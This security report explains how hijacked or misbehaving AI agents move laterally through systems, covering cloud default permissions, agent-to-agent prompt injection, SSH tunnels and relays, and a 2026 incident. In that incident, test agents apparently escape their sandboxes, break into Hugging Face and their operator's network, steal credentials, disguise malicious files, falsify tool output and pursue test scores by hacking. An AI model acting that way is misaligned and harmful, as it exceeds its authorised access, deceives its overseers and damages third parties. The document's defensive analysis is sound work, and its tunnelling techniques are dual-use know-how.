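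Short-lived credentials give an intruder less time to use them, but they can't fully compensate for an account that logs in everywhere. Dunagan and colleagues tested this by assuming that every machine destroyed its tickets immediately after each login, so an intruder had to wait for users to log in again. From the median starting point, the intruder could still reach more than 700 machines within a day.

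### Default identities on cloud platforms

Vertex AI is a Google platform where companies build and run agents. In *Double Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describe deploying a deliberately malicious agent there in a controlled environment. They extracted the credentials of the default identity that Google had attached to the agent. With those credentials, they could read all the files in the customer project's cloud storage, whether or not the agent needed them.

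The credentials also worked on parts of the platform that belonged to Google. The researchers downloaded private software that ordinary customer accounts could not open, and found the names of other internal resources. However, they could not open one restricted storage area, and Google told them that separate controls prevented anyone using these credentials from altering the software in production.

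The scopes on the identity's token, which limit the services it can be used with, covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The agent still could not read anyone's email, because that also required a separate permission, which Google does not grant by default. Unit 42 accepts that this was an effective barrier, but criticises Google for setting such broad scopes and not letting customers change them. If an administrator later granted the missing permission, the scopes would not stop the agent.

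Google has since revised its documentation to explain which identities the platform uses, and changed the way customers deploy agents. It recommends that customers replace the default identity with one that has only the permissions their agent needs. Unit 42 describes only its own research, although the title of OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) could suggest that criminals had used the weakness.

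Because the researchers wrote the malicious agent themselves, their test does not show that an outsider could hijack a legitimate one. It does support the premise that a hijacked agent may have far more access than its task requires. Separate research by the security company XM Cyber, *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), found a path in the other direction, in which default settings on Vertex AI let users with few privileges take over more powerful service identities.

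AgentCore, Amazon's equivalent platform for running agents, had a similar problem. Its starter toolkit automatically creates the necessary permissions, but Unit 42 found that these covered the whole cloud account instead of the individual agent. A hijacked agent could read other agents' memories, download their software and start any other agent in the account, including one with more privileges. After Unit 42 reported this in November 2025, Amazon added a warning that the default permissions were for development and testing, and said that customers should never use them in production.

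The toolkit's default permissions let every agent reach every other. Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty agents and each independently has a 2% chance of being hijacked in a year. If each agent had access only to its own data, an intruder would have a 2% chance of reaching any particular agent's data. With the default permissions, hijacking any of the twenty would be enough, so the chance would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A minor agent with overly broad permissions can therefore be a serious risk to an important one.

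### Three kinds of reach

Although the intruder in the software company had to connect from one machine to the next, a hijacked agent may not need to. There are three ways its reach can extend:

- **Across the network:** the intruder uses open routes and credentials to get into other machines.
- **Across online services:** the agent uses access that someone has already delegated to it, with no new network path.
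- **From agent to agent:** the hijacked agent produces text that hijacks another agent when it reads it.

Dana's agent might have permission to read her email and edit the firm's online project records. Together, these permissions give anyone who can email Dana a path to the records, even though neither permission seems especially dangerous alone and the two systems have no direct connection. Schneider calls such an agent a trust bridge because it connects a source that outsiders can write to with a system that was never meant to take their instructions.

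Schneider describes two demonstrations by security researchers. One involved Prowler, a security scanner for cloud accounts. The researchers hid instructions in the labels on cloud machines, and an AI agent that read the labels used tools beyond its intended scope. The other was a staged scenario for Open Mercato, a framework for business software, in which a customer's comment on an order carried instructions to a customer-service agent. Both demonstrations show a possible path, but not how often it exists in real deployments. The damage also depends on the agent's tools. In the Prowler case, the agent would have needed tools with write access to change anything in the cloud account.

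Network segmentation does little to limit this kind of reach. A firewall that lets Dana's agent connect to her email and the project records will usually still let it connect when an attacker is directing it. The company has to limit what the agent can do inside each service, or avoid giving one agent both permissions.

### Spread from agent to agent

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has developed into something closer to malware. They define "promptware" as text, images or audio that an attacker designs to make a language model carry out malicious actions. Lateral movement is the sixth of seven stages in their model of an attack.

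An attack can spread from a compromised agent within one device or between devices. On a single device, the hijacked agent may trigger another agent in the same application, or use that application's permissions to operate another application. Between devices, the hostile text may copy itself into messages to other users, or end up in a shared database or code repository where another AI application later reads it.

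Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, shows how hostile text can copy itself between AI email assistants. An assistant that read an infected email would include the same instructions in messages it sent, and these could infect the recipients' assistants. The original email also stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it again. Once an assistant had read the first email, the worm could spread without further action by the attacker.

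Brodt and colleagues describe this as a change from a 1:1 attack to a 1:n attack, in which one successful injection can compromise many systems. The number of hijacked agents depends on R, the average number of further agents that each one hijacks. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out, and its expected size is 1/(1 − R), including the first agent. That gives two agents for R = 0.5 and ten for R = 0.9. If R is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable agents.

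Their review covers 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, and lists some form of lateral movement in 11 of them, none from 2023. The 11 include AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through code repositories. These cases are good evidence that text can carry an attack from one agent to another, but they don't show that large outbreaks are likely. Many of the 36 are researchers' demonstrations, and the sample consists of prominent cases, so it can't be used to estimate R for agents in ordinary use.

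An attack can also get past network segmentation through the text that agents exchange. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a population of agents in which an attack spreads through technical connections and through persuasion by agents that others trust. Suppose each hijacked agent hijacks an average of 0.8 others through technical connections and 1.1 through persuasion, giving a reproduction number R of 1.9. Removing every technical connection would reduce R to 1.1, which is still above 1, so the attack could continue to spread.

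Nagaraj and Lee also argue that agents with the same underlying model share its weaknesses, so adding more of them does not diversify the risk. This is plausible, because text that fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling another. However, the agents may have different instructions, tools and safeguards, which could stop the same text from working on all of them. The paper is theoretical, with illustrative numbers, and Nagaraj and Lee leave fitting its model to real deployments as an open problem.

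A company can limit the damage by reducing an agent's authority each time it delegates a task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) formalizes this idea. Each agent in a chain has a scope, which determines the resources it may use, and a budget for potential damage. Its maximum blast radius is the set of resources within its scope whose damage scores fit within its remaining budget. An agent can pass on only the scope and budget it has, so each agent's maximum blast radius is contained in that of the agent before it. This is written BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁), where pᵢ is the agent at position i. An attacker who hijacks a subagent is therefore limited to that subagent's scope and remaining budget.

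The guarantee depends on realistic damage scores, which someone has to assign before the agents run. It also limits only what the subagent can do with its own authority. If the main agent acts on a hostile report from the subagent, the attacker gains the main agent's blast radius, which may be much larger.

### Whether this is still lateral movement

One objection is that only movement across the network counts as lateral movement. ATT&CK defines the term as entering and controlling remote systems, and an agent that reads its user's email has not taken control of anything new. Brodt and colleagues use the term more loosely. In four of their 11 cases, the movement consisted of abusing permissions that the AI application already had. If the term covers every misuse of a connected service, lateral movement becomes hard to distinguish from ordinary data theft.

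Security professionals already use "lateral movement" for more than connections between machines. MITRE's list of lateral movement techniques includes logging in to cloud services, using stolen application tokens and planting malicious content in shared storage. It also includes internal spearphishing, in which an intruder uses one employee's account to deceive another employee. MITRE ATT&CK's *Internal Spearphishing* (2019) predates the current generation of AI agents. It would be odd to exclude an email that deceives an employee's agent when one that deceives the employee can count as lateral movement.

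A reasonable test for lateral movement is whether the attacker has gained control of another machine, account or agent. An attacker who hijacks Dana's agent and reads her email through its connector has used the agent's existing access but has not moved laterally. If they find a password in her email and log in to the payroll server, or send a message that hijacks Omar's agent, they have. The email connector matters in both cases, so a defender should include it in the graph of possible attack paths even when its misuse is only data theft.

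## Tunnels, port forwarding and relays

An intruder on one machine needs a network route to the next, and ordinary features such as tunnels and relays can provide one even where a firewall seems to block it. A tunnel is a connection that carries other traffic inside it, so anyone watching the path sees only the outer connection. A relay is a machine or service that makes requests for another that cannot make them directly. People routinely use both to work from home, repair distant servers and install software. An agent with a shell can often use them too, and its owner may not notice the new route.

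### Why blocking inbound connections is not enough

Many office firewalls refuse connections from outside but let staff open connections to the internet. NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* describes how a firewall handles these outgoing connections. When an office laptop contacts an outside server, the firewall checks the attempt against its rules and, if they permit it, records both machines' addresses and ports in a table. Once the two machines complete their opening exchange, the firewall lets through all later traffic that matches the entry, including replies such as a requested web page, which it would otherwise block.

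A rule against inbound connections therefore controls who can open a connection, but not who sends commands over it once it is open. A hostile program on Dana's laptop can open a command-and-control connection and receive its instructions as replies. Agents that use a cloud model normally work the same way, because the model's tool requests also arrive as replies. Blocking all outbound traffic would stop these agents as well as the intruder.

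More advanced firewalls inspect the content of traffic as well as its addresses. NIST's example is a firewall that recognises instant messages on a port normally used for web pages. Encryption makes this inspection harder. Some companies route traffic through a gateway that can decrypt it, check it and encrypt it again. These gateways pass along whatever they cannot decrypt, so a tunnel with its own encryption may get through.

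### Port forwarding in secure shell

Secure shell (SSH) is a standard for logging in to another machine over an encrypted connection. It can also carry other programs' traffic, which is called port forwarding. Suppose Dana is at home and needs her firm's project database, which accepts connections only from inside the office. She has a login on an SSH server in the office that staff can reach from outside. With local forwarding, her laptop sends database requests through the SSH connection, and the server passes them to the database. The firewall gives Dana direct access only to the SSH server, but forwarding lets her reach the database as well. The database records the SSH server as the source of her requests.

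Remote forwarding works in the other direction. Omar is testing a website on his office computer and wants a client to try it. He opens an SSH connection from his computer to a rented server on the internet and sets it up so that the server accepts visitors on one of its ports and sends their traffic back through the connection. Outsiders can now use a service inside the office, even though the office firewall still refuses every inbound connection, as Omar configured it to.

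*SSH Connection Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006), the technical standard for these features, requires only the client and server to agree. The client must explicitly request remote forwarding and reject any forwarded connection it did not request. In local forwarding, the server can accept or refuse each destination. The firewall is not involved in either exchange. Forwarded connections are also independent of the login session, so they can continue after the user closes the shell. An administrator who ends a suspicious session should check that nothing is still running through the same SSH connection.

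In a companion standard, *SSH Protocol Architecture* (2006), Ylonen and Lonvick warned that forwarded traffic could be "undetectably tunneled through a firewall" and asked software makers to give administrators control over it. OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, allows forwarding by default, but administrators can restrict it to one direction or turn it off entirely, according to its manual, *sshd_config(5)*. According to the same manual, turning forwarding off does not improve security unless users also lose shell access, because they can install their own forwarding programs. Removing shell access is a problem for coding agents, since a shell is often their main tool.

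Administrators can also restrict an SSH key to one command and to the address it may be used from, as NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* describes. A key that can only start the nightly backup is of little use for exploring a network, provided the administrator has also disabled forwarding for it. The address limit does not help if the hijacked agent is already on the permitted machine. When NIST published the guidance in 2015, many organisations did not know how many SSH keys they had, and some large ones had hundreds of thousands or even millions for automated jobs. NIST warns that keys that may look harmless individually can together form webs of trust through which an intruder can move from system to system.

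### Proxies and virtual private networks

A proxy is a relay for network connections. As NIST explains, each successful request through a proxy gateway creates two connections, one from the client to the proxy and one from the proxy to the destination. Companies often use proxies defensively, to inspect traffic and hide internal addresses from outsiders. An intruder can also use a proxy to reach machines that would refuse a direct connection.

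SSH can provide a proxy of this kind through dynamic forwarding, which documentation distributed with Debian Linux describes as a variation of local forwarding. Ordinary local forwarding leads to a destination chosen in advance, while dynamic forwarding lets a program choose a new destination for each connection, as long as the SSH server can reach it. If the architects' SSH server can reach 40 internal services, Dana's database forward opens a route to one of them, while a general-purpose proxy opens routes to all 40. She would still need a working credential for any service that requires one.

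A virtual private network (VPN) connects a remote computer to a private network over the internet. Dana's laptop opens an encrypted connection to a gateway at the office, and she can then use internal services as if she were at her desk. Other programs on the laptop, including a hijacked agent, can use the connection too unless the administrator restricts it. Requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in does not prevent this, because the agent can wait until Dana has signed in.

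### Tunnels built into developer tools

Programmers often write code on one computer and run it on another, so some code editors come with a tunnel. MITRE's *Remote Access Tools* (2025) calls this IDE tunnelling (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a program for writing and testing code). These tunnels combine SSH, port forwarding, file sharing and debugging in one connection. The remote machine connects out to a cloud service run by the tool's maker, and the programmer reaches the machine through that service, sometimes from a web page.

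A network administrator who sees this traffic may take it for normal use of a reputable company's product, and often it is. But anyone who controls the account linked to the tunnel can control the machine. Some tools reconnect automatically, and MITRE notes that intruders can set them to start when the computer does, so closing the tunnel once may not keep it closed.

Administrators can control Microsoft's developer tunnels more precisely than a custom forwarding program. According to MITRE, they can ban anonymous access, accept only accounts from approved organisations, or turn the feature off.

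### Services that fetch things for others

Companies often block internet access on the machines that build their software. These machines still need third-party components, so a company may run a package mirror, an internal server that downloads the components and passes them on.

Firewall rules usually apply to pairs of machines. One rule lets the build server contact the mirror, and another lets the mirror contact the public registry. Each is reasonable, but together they give the build server an indirect route to the internet that no rule explicitly allows. The build server may be able to influence what the mirror requests and receive what comes back. The request itself can also carry information out, because it has to identify the item requested. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a package server provided a way out.

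Attackers used relays to reach isolated networks long before AI agents. MITRE's *Proxy* (2020) records that the hacking group Strider used servers with both internal and internet access to steal data from parts of a network with no direct internet connection. The Lazarus Group used a compromised router to move between a company's main network and a restricted segment. Segmentation failed in both cases because the intruders controlled a machine with a connection to each side.

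### How the features compare

| Feature | Who opens the connection | Assumption it upsets | What an observer on the path can see | Trace it leaves | How to restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local SSH forwarding | The user's machine connects to an SSH server, which connects to the target | Access to the SSH server is access to that machine only | An encrypted SSH connection, its size and its timing | Login on the SSH server; connections from it to the target | Turn it off on the server, or limit the targets |
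| Remote SSH forwarding | A machine inside connects to a server outside | Blocking inbound connections keeps outsiders away from internal services | An outbound SSH connection | A long-lived connection from an SSH program | Permit outbound SSH only to approved servers |
| General-purpose proxy | The client connects to the proxy, which connects to each destination | Blocking a direct route blocks access | A connection to the proxy; encryption may hide the final destination | Proxy logs; unusual connections between internal machines | Require a login and limit destinations |
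| VPN | The remote machine connects to a gateway | A machine on the internal network is on the premises | An encrypted connection to the gateway | Login times and addresses at the gateway | Use a managed gateway and limit what each user can reach |
| Developer-tool tunnel | Both ends connect out to the toolmaker's service | Traffic to a reputable company is ordinary web use | Encrypted traffic to the toolmaker's tunnel service | A new process, a settings file and connections to the service | Turn it off, or accept only approved accounts |
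| Fetching service | The client contacts the service, which contacts the outside source | A machine with no internet access cannot exchange data with outsiders | Two separate connections, the outer one from the service | Request logs on the service | Limit the sources and what clients can request |

Ylonen and Lonvick's word "undetectably" describes a tunnel's contents better than its existence. They note that traffic patterns in an SSH session can reveal a password's length. MITRE's *Protocol Tunneling* (2020) lists clues for defenders, such as a connection opened by a program that does not normally use the network, or far more data flowing one way than the other. Some of these clues are visible only on the machine itself, so a company that watches only its firewall will miss them.

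### How ATT&CK classifies them

ATT&CK divides these features among four entries, and one intrusion can match all of them. MITRE's *Remote Services* (2017) covers an intruder who logs in to another machine with a valid account, for example over SSH. Protocol tunnelling means carrying one kind of traffic inside another, and internal proxying means passing traffic through a machine inside the network. MITRE's *External Remote Services* (2017) covers VPNs and other internet-facing services, including those exposed without a login.

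| ATT&CK entry | Closest features | Mitigations that MITRE lists |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Services | SSH and remote-desktop logins | Audits; disabling unneeded services; limiting network access; multi-factor authentication; unique passwords; limiting accounts |
| Protocol Tunneling | Local and remote SSH forwarding | Filtering traffic; network intrusion prevention |
| Proxy: Internal Proxy | General-purpose proxies and other internal relays | Network intrusion prevention |
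| External Remote Services | VPNs and remote-access gateways | Disabling unneeded services; managed gateways; multi-factor authentication; segmentation; blocking the Tor anonymity network |
| Remote Access Tools: IDE Tunneling | Developer-tool tunnels | Restricting or disabling the feature |

The list offers the least for internal proxies. Network intrusion prevention looks for the signatures of known malware, which an ordinary SSH program doesn't have, and MITRE concedes that attackers are likely to change their tools to avoid it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1090 Proxy* adds a more useful measure for cloud networks, which is to limit the traffic allowed between systems. Attackers can get around blocks on known bad destinations by disguising where their traffic is going, according to the part of MITRE's *Proxy* on chains of several proxies.

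A package mirror does not fit any of these entries neatly. Internal Proxy is the closest, but it describes a compromised machine carrying an intruder's commands, whereas a mirror can provide a way out while working as its owner intended. A defender using only the catalogue could overlook the mirror.

MITRE lists an AI agent under both tunnelling and proxying. In a breach of Mexican government systems, the intruder instructed Claude Code to connect to victims' machines through SSH tunnels and used it to keep access to the internal network through proxies. This is evidence that an agent can operate tunnels and proxies when told to, although the agent here was the intruder's own tool.

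### Three hard cases

Omar, a developer, opens an authorised tunnel to his office computer to fix the payroll program from home. A hijacked agent on that computer could open an unauthorised tunnel of the same kind, using the same software and account. MITRE's *Detect malicious IDE extension install/usage and IDE tunneling* (2025) treats a developer tool starting on a server or a non-developer's machine as a warning sign. This would help detect a tunnel on the payroll server, but not one on Omar's computer, where developer tools are expected.

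Using a language model to read the logs does not remove the difficulty. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 scenarios of malicious and harmless activity. Several models were good at identifying data theft, but on the other tasks, including finding lateral movement, the models often reported harmless activity as an attack. Unusual names and large volumes of activity seemed to trigger these false alarms, and a long debugging session could easily produce both. Better models may make fewer such mistakes, but even a perfect model could not tell from the logs whether Omar approved the tunnel if nobody recorded the decision.

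A package mirror that fetches packages on demand is a relay, though a narrow one. A mirror that downloads a fixed list of packages every night and serves them from its own disk is not a relay, because a request from the build server causes no outside connection. If a mirror will fetch from any address a client names, it is effectively a general-purpose proxy. The fixed list is safest, but programmers have to wait when they need a new package.

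Suppose one program can read confidential drawings but has no internet access, another has internet access but cannot read the drawings, and both can write to the same folder. The second program becomes a relay for the first if it uploads whatever it finds in the folder, or if it is an agent that follows instructions left there. The folder itself is neither a tunnel nor a relay, because it carries no network connection and makes no requests. If the folder is on a disk that both programs use directly, a network firewall cannot block the exchange between them, and the only trace of it may be in the records of file changes.

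The owner can make the folder one-way, but either direction leaves one risk open. If only the internet-connected program can write to it, the drawings cannot leave through the folder, but hostile text can still come in. Giving write access only to the confidential program keeps hostile text from entering through the folder but lets the drawings out. MITRE recommends preventing unnecessary remote access to shared files, and the same caution makes sense for folders shared between sandboxes.

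### Should companies ban tunnels?

Disabling port forwarding causes almost no disruption on many servers. *SSH Tunneling*, a guide from a company that sells SSH software, recommends disabling it wherever nobody needs it. For example, a server meant only for file transfers could provide unintended access to the internal network if forwarding is on. Tenable's *Host SSH daemon, if enabled, must disable TCP forwarding* describes a similar rule for machines that host virtual machines, with no reported effect on their normal operation.

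Bans are much more disruptive where people work remotely. ThinLinc, a remote-desktop product, doesn't work without SSH forwarding. ThinLinc's *Disabling port forwarding*, an older manual page, describes a compromise that limits forwarding to connections within the server itself. Banning VPNs would cut Dana off from the office, and banning developer tunnels would make Omar travel in to fix a fault he could have fixed from home. Staff who lose an approved tool may also set up an unapproved one, which is harder to monitor.

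A ban is also difficult to enforce. The *SSH Tunneling* guide points out that only a server or a firewall can prevent forwarding in practice, and a company does not control every server on the internet. A company with some of its own servers in a public cloud also cannot block all outside SSH servers. A list of permitted destinations is more precise, but someone has to maintain it.

The better policy is probably to turn tunnels off by default and allow them only for particular people and machines, through gateways the company manages. The rule can be stricter for agents than for people. Most coding tasks don't require a tunnel, so forbidding agents to open them would disrupt little work. But the company can enforce that rule only if the agent has its own account or sandbox. If the agent runs under a developer's account with full permissions, any rule that lets the developer open a tunnel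 also lets the agent open one.

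## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and moved from machine to machine inside them. The agents were trying to pass a test. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and no outsider had hijacked them.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of lateral movement by AI agents. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own logs, OpenAI published a technical report in August, and outside researchers read what the agents had written while they worked. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, when it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it but did not know whose system it was. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own.

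### The test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and must build a working attack. To prove success, the agent must retrieve a "flag", a string of data held on the target machine. The instructions allowed the agent to exploit only the specified vulnerability.

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal server running JFrog Artifactory, a fetching service of the kind described in the last section.

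According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with reduced safeguards.

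### The message board

The events leading to the intrusion began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, an agent received a task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to make the package server fetch them, but discovered that it could store files on the server. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking if anyone had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the server.

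By 26 May the agents had also reached the internet through a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests that the attacker cannot send directly. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI started training the persistent model on 11 June. That model had access to the same server, and so to the messages earlier models had left.

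On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a flaw in how the server renewed access tokens and used it to gain administrator access. Their activity overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw, stopped giving new research jobs the shared credential and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, agents reached a public website again.

### From the sandbox to production

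On 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes. The second tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent then exploited the package server, which was allowed to make connections that the agent was not, and reached the internet through it.

The agents also looked for a more convenient base outside OpenAI. They took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put online without a login. They did not breach Modal's own platform. The application belonged to a related benchmark, CyberGym, and the agents then used it as a relay.

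Agents in several test runs inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their tasks. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face tokens, all with permission to upload files, that users had exposed in a public dataset. It posted the tokens on the message board. At this stage the agents could do only what ordinary users of the site can.

Hugging Face uses servers called workers to automatically process the datasets that users upload. Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made a worker disclose its own files, including production credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, an agent used a different flaw to run its own commands on a worker. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

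| Movement | What provided the route | What provided the access |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to internet | The package server | A flaw in the server |
| Internet to Hugging Face user accounts | The public website | Leaked user tokens |
| User account to production worker | Automatic processing of uploads | Flaws in the processing software |
| Worker to the host underneath it | The worker ran on that host | Permissions available to the worker |
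| Worker to other clusters | A tool for managing access to clusters | A credential that the worker could read |
| Outside machine to private code | Hugging Face's VPN | Keys taken from stored secrets |

Only two of these six movements relied on a software flaw. The other four used existing credentials or permissions, much like the attacks in the Los Alamos data. Once the agents had taken over one worker, they found most of what they needed for the next step on machines they already controlled.

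Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used the credential for the access-management tool to list about 54 possible destinations. It could also view as much of one cluster as an administrator could, but could not change anything there. Early the next morning, agents started their own programs in two other connected clusters. They had gone from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

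The agents had also taken a key to Hugging Face's VPN. On the evening of 12 July they used it to enrol the hijacked machine at Modal in the VPN. This got them past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's source code, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private datasets and altered one private repository, although the change never reached production. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

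The agents controlled the workers through a public dataset on Hugging Face. They left commands there, and the workers fetched the commands and uploaded the results to the same place. A firewall would have had difficulty blocking this traffic, since Hugging Face's servers have legitimate reasons to contact Hugging Face.

### Scale and pace

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, covering four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions (44%), an average of more than five a minute.

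Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), but the few that succeeded were enough. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path.

### Movement inside OpenAI

Agents also attacked the company that was testing them. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. The activity is arguably closer than the intrusion to the risk that most companies face from agents, because the agents moved through their own operator's network.

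On 9 July agents tried a supply-chain attack. They tricked the package server into storing a container image they controlled under the name of a trusted one, so any machine requesting the trusted image could have run theirs. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. On 13 July agents ran their own code on the package server and stole the key it used to sign access tokens, which let them issue themselves administrator credentials.

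The most serious movement came on 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents adapted a published attack on Linux, the package server's operating system, to break out of a container and take over its host. They then moved through the connected environment, gaining administrator control of a Kubernetes cluster and reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that may have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet.

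In a separate test run that day, agents built on a different internal model became administrators without repeating the original break-in. They found the means to decrypt and use the stolen signing key in a part of the package server that anyone on the network could read, where earlier agents had left them. If a company stops an agent but leaves the credentials it stole valid, another agent may find and use them.

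At 17:34 UTC, agents captured the flag in the challenge they were supposed to be solving. Three minutes later, OpenAI's staff began shutting down the tests.

### What the outside investigators found

Two employees of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. The transcripts included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do.

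OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the message board, posting over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. The board's users were at most 6% of all the agents, assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part.

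The board probably influenced the agents, since agents wrote that they were joining because their peers were. But most were already looking for a way to cheat when they found it, so they were not a random sample of the agents OpenAI had launched, and their behavior can't be attributed to the board alone.

The board also made the group more capable. When one agent found a credential or a flaw, hundreds of others could use it within hours. One agent inherited the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and began organising the others, issuing roughly 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing.

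The attack had weakened considerably before Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and by early that morning the attack's eleven most important coordinators were gone. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. The remaining agents still got into the VPN and downloaded the private code. Nobody can tell from this case how far the full group would have gone.

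OpenAI chose the period METR reviewed, 26 June to 13 July, and the agreed scope left out the earlier events in training, the movement inside OpenAI's network and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR writes that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR accepted no payment, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to allow such investigations in future influenced some of its drafting decisions.

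The transcripts were also much too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

The counts are more reliable than the interpretation, because tracing messages to their source was much easier than working out why an agent did something. In a random sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and identified a likely author for six more.

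### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal answers. It calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. But according to METR, the agents could already produce the right answer to any task, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. METR says they did not use this method because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way.

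OpenAI had never set up such a check, but if METR is right, the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool one.

METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, while 21 mentioned helping their peers. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully, and an agent might want another agent's records for either reason. The evidence favours METR's account, but not by enough to dismiss OpenAI's.

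If agents are trying to steal a test's answers, a company can protect the test by keeping the answers somewhere safe. Agents trying to fool the scorer, however, have a reason to attack anything that might reveal how it works and to falsify their own records. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made a tool appear to return something other than its real output. All the cases it found were small trials, and none erased earlier entries.

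Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account of the attack, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He noted that every destructive command it sent to the cloud provider was in a mode that only simulates the result. METR also found some restraint. One agent decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering.

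Agents gave malicious files innocent descriptions and worked around Hugging Face's security checks. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A handful considered alerting a human, but none did. Even when they avoided causing damage, these agents were using access that they knew nobody had authorised.

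The companies' accounts also differ from METR's on how many attackers there were. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how "the agent" moved through the company's systems, whereas METR counted about 700 agents. The two descriptions are compatible, because hundreds of agents that share credentials, tools and an outside base can look like a single intruder to the company they are attacking.

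### What made it possible

Many of the agents had tasks that they could not complete honestly. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, which is higher than OpenAI's 22%. Models may have passed some of those tasks by another method, or the estimate may be too high. In either case, the agents most likely to look for help were those with no legitimate way to finish.

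A less persistent model might have given up. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Training had also rewarded some of this behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

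Shared infrastructure connected agents that should have been isolated. A shared credential was central to the June takeover, but removing it did not prevent the July takeover. Agents could still use the basic permissions they needed for installing software to leave messages, because Artifactory, the package server, did not keep its users' activity separate. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from that environment and tightened the environment's isolation and network rules.

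Weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems also contributed to the intrusion. Its processing software ran instructions hidden in uploaded data, and its workers could read credentials that opened other systems. Some of its permission limits worked. When a GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a host's temporary credentials, the cluster let it view that host but denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got much further with different credentials.

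### What the case is evidence for

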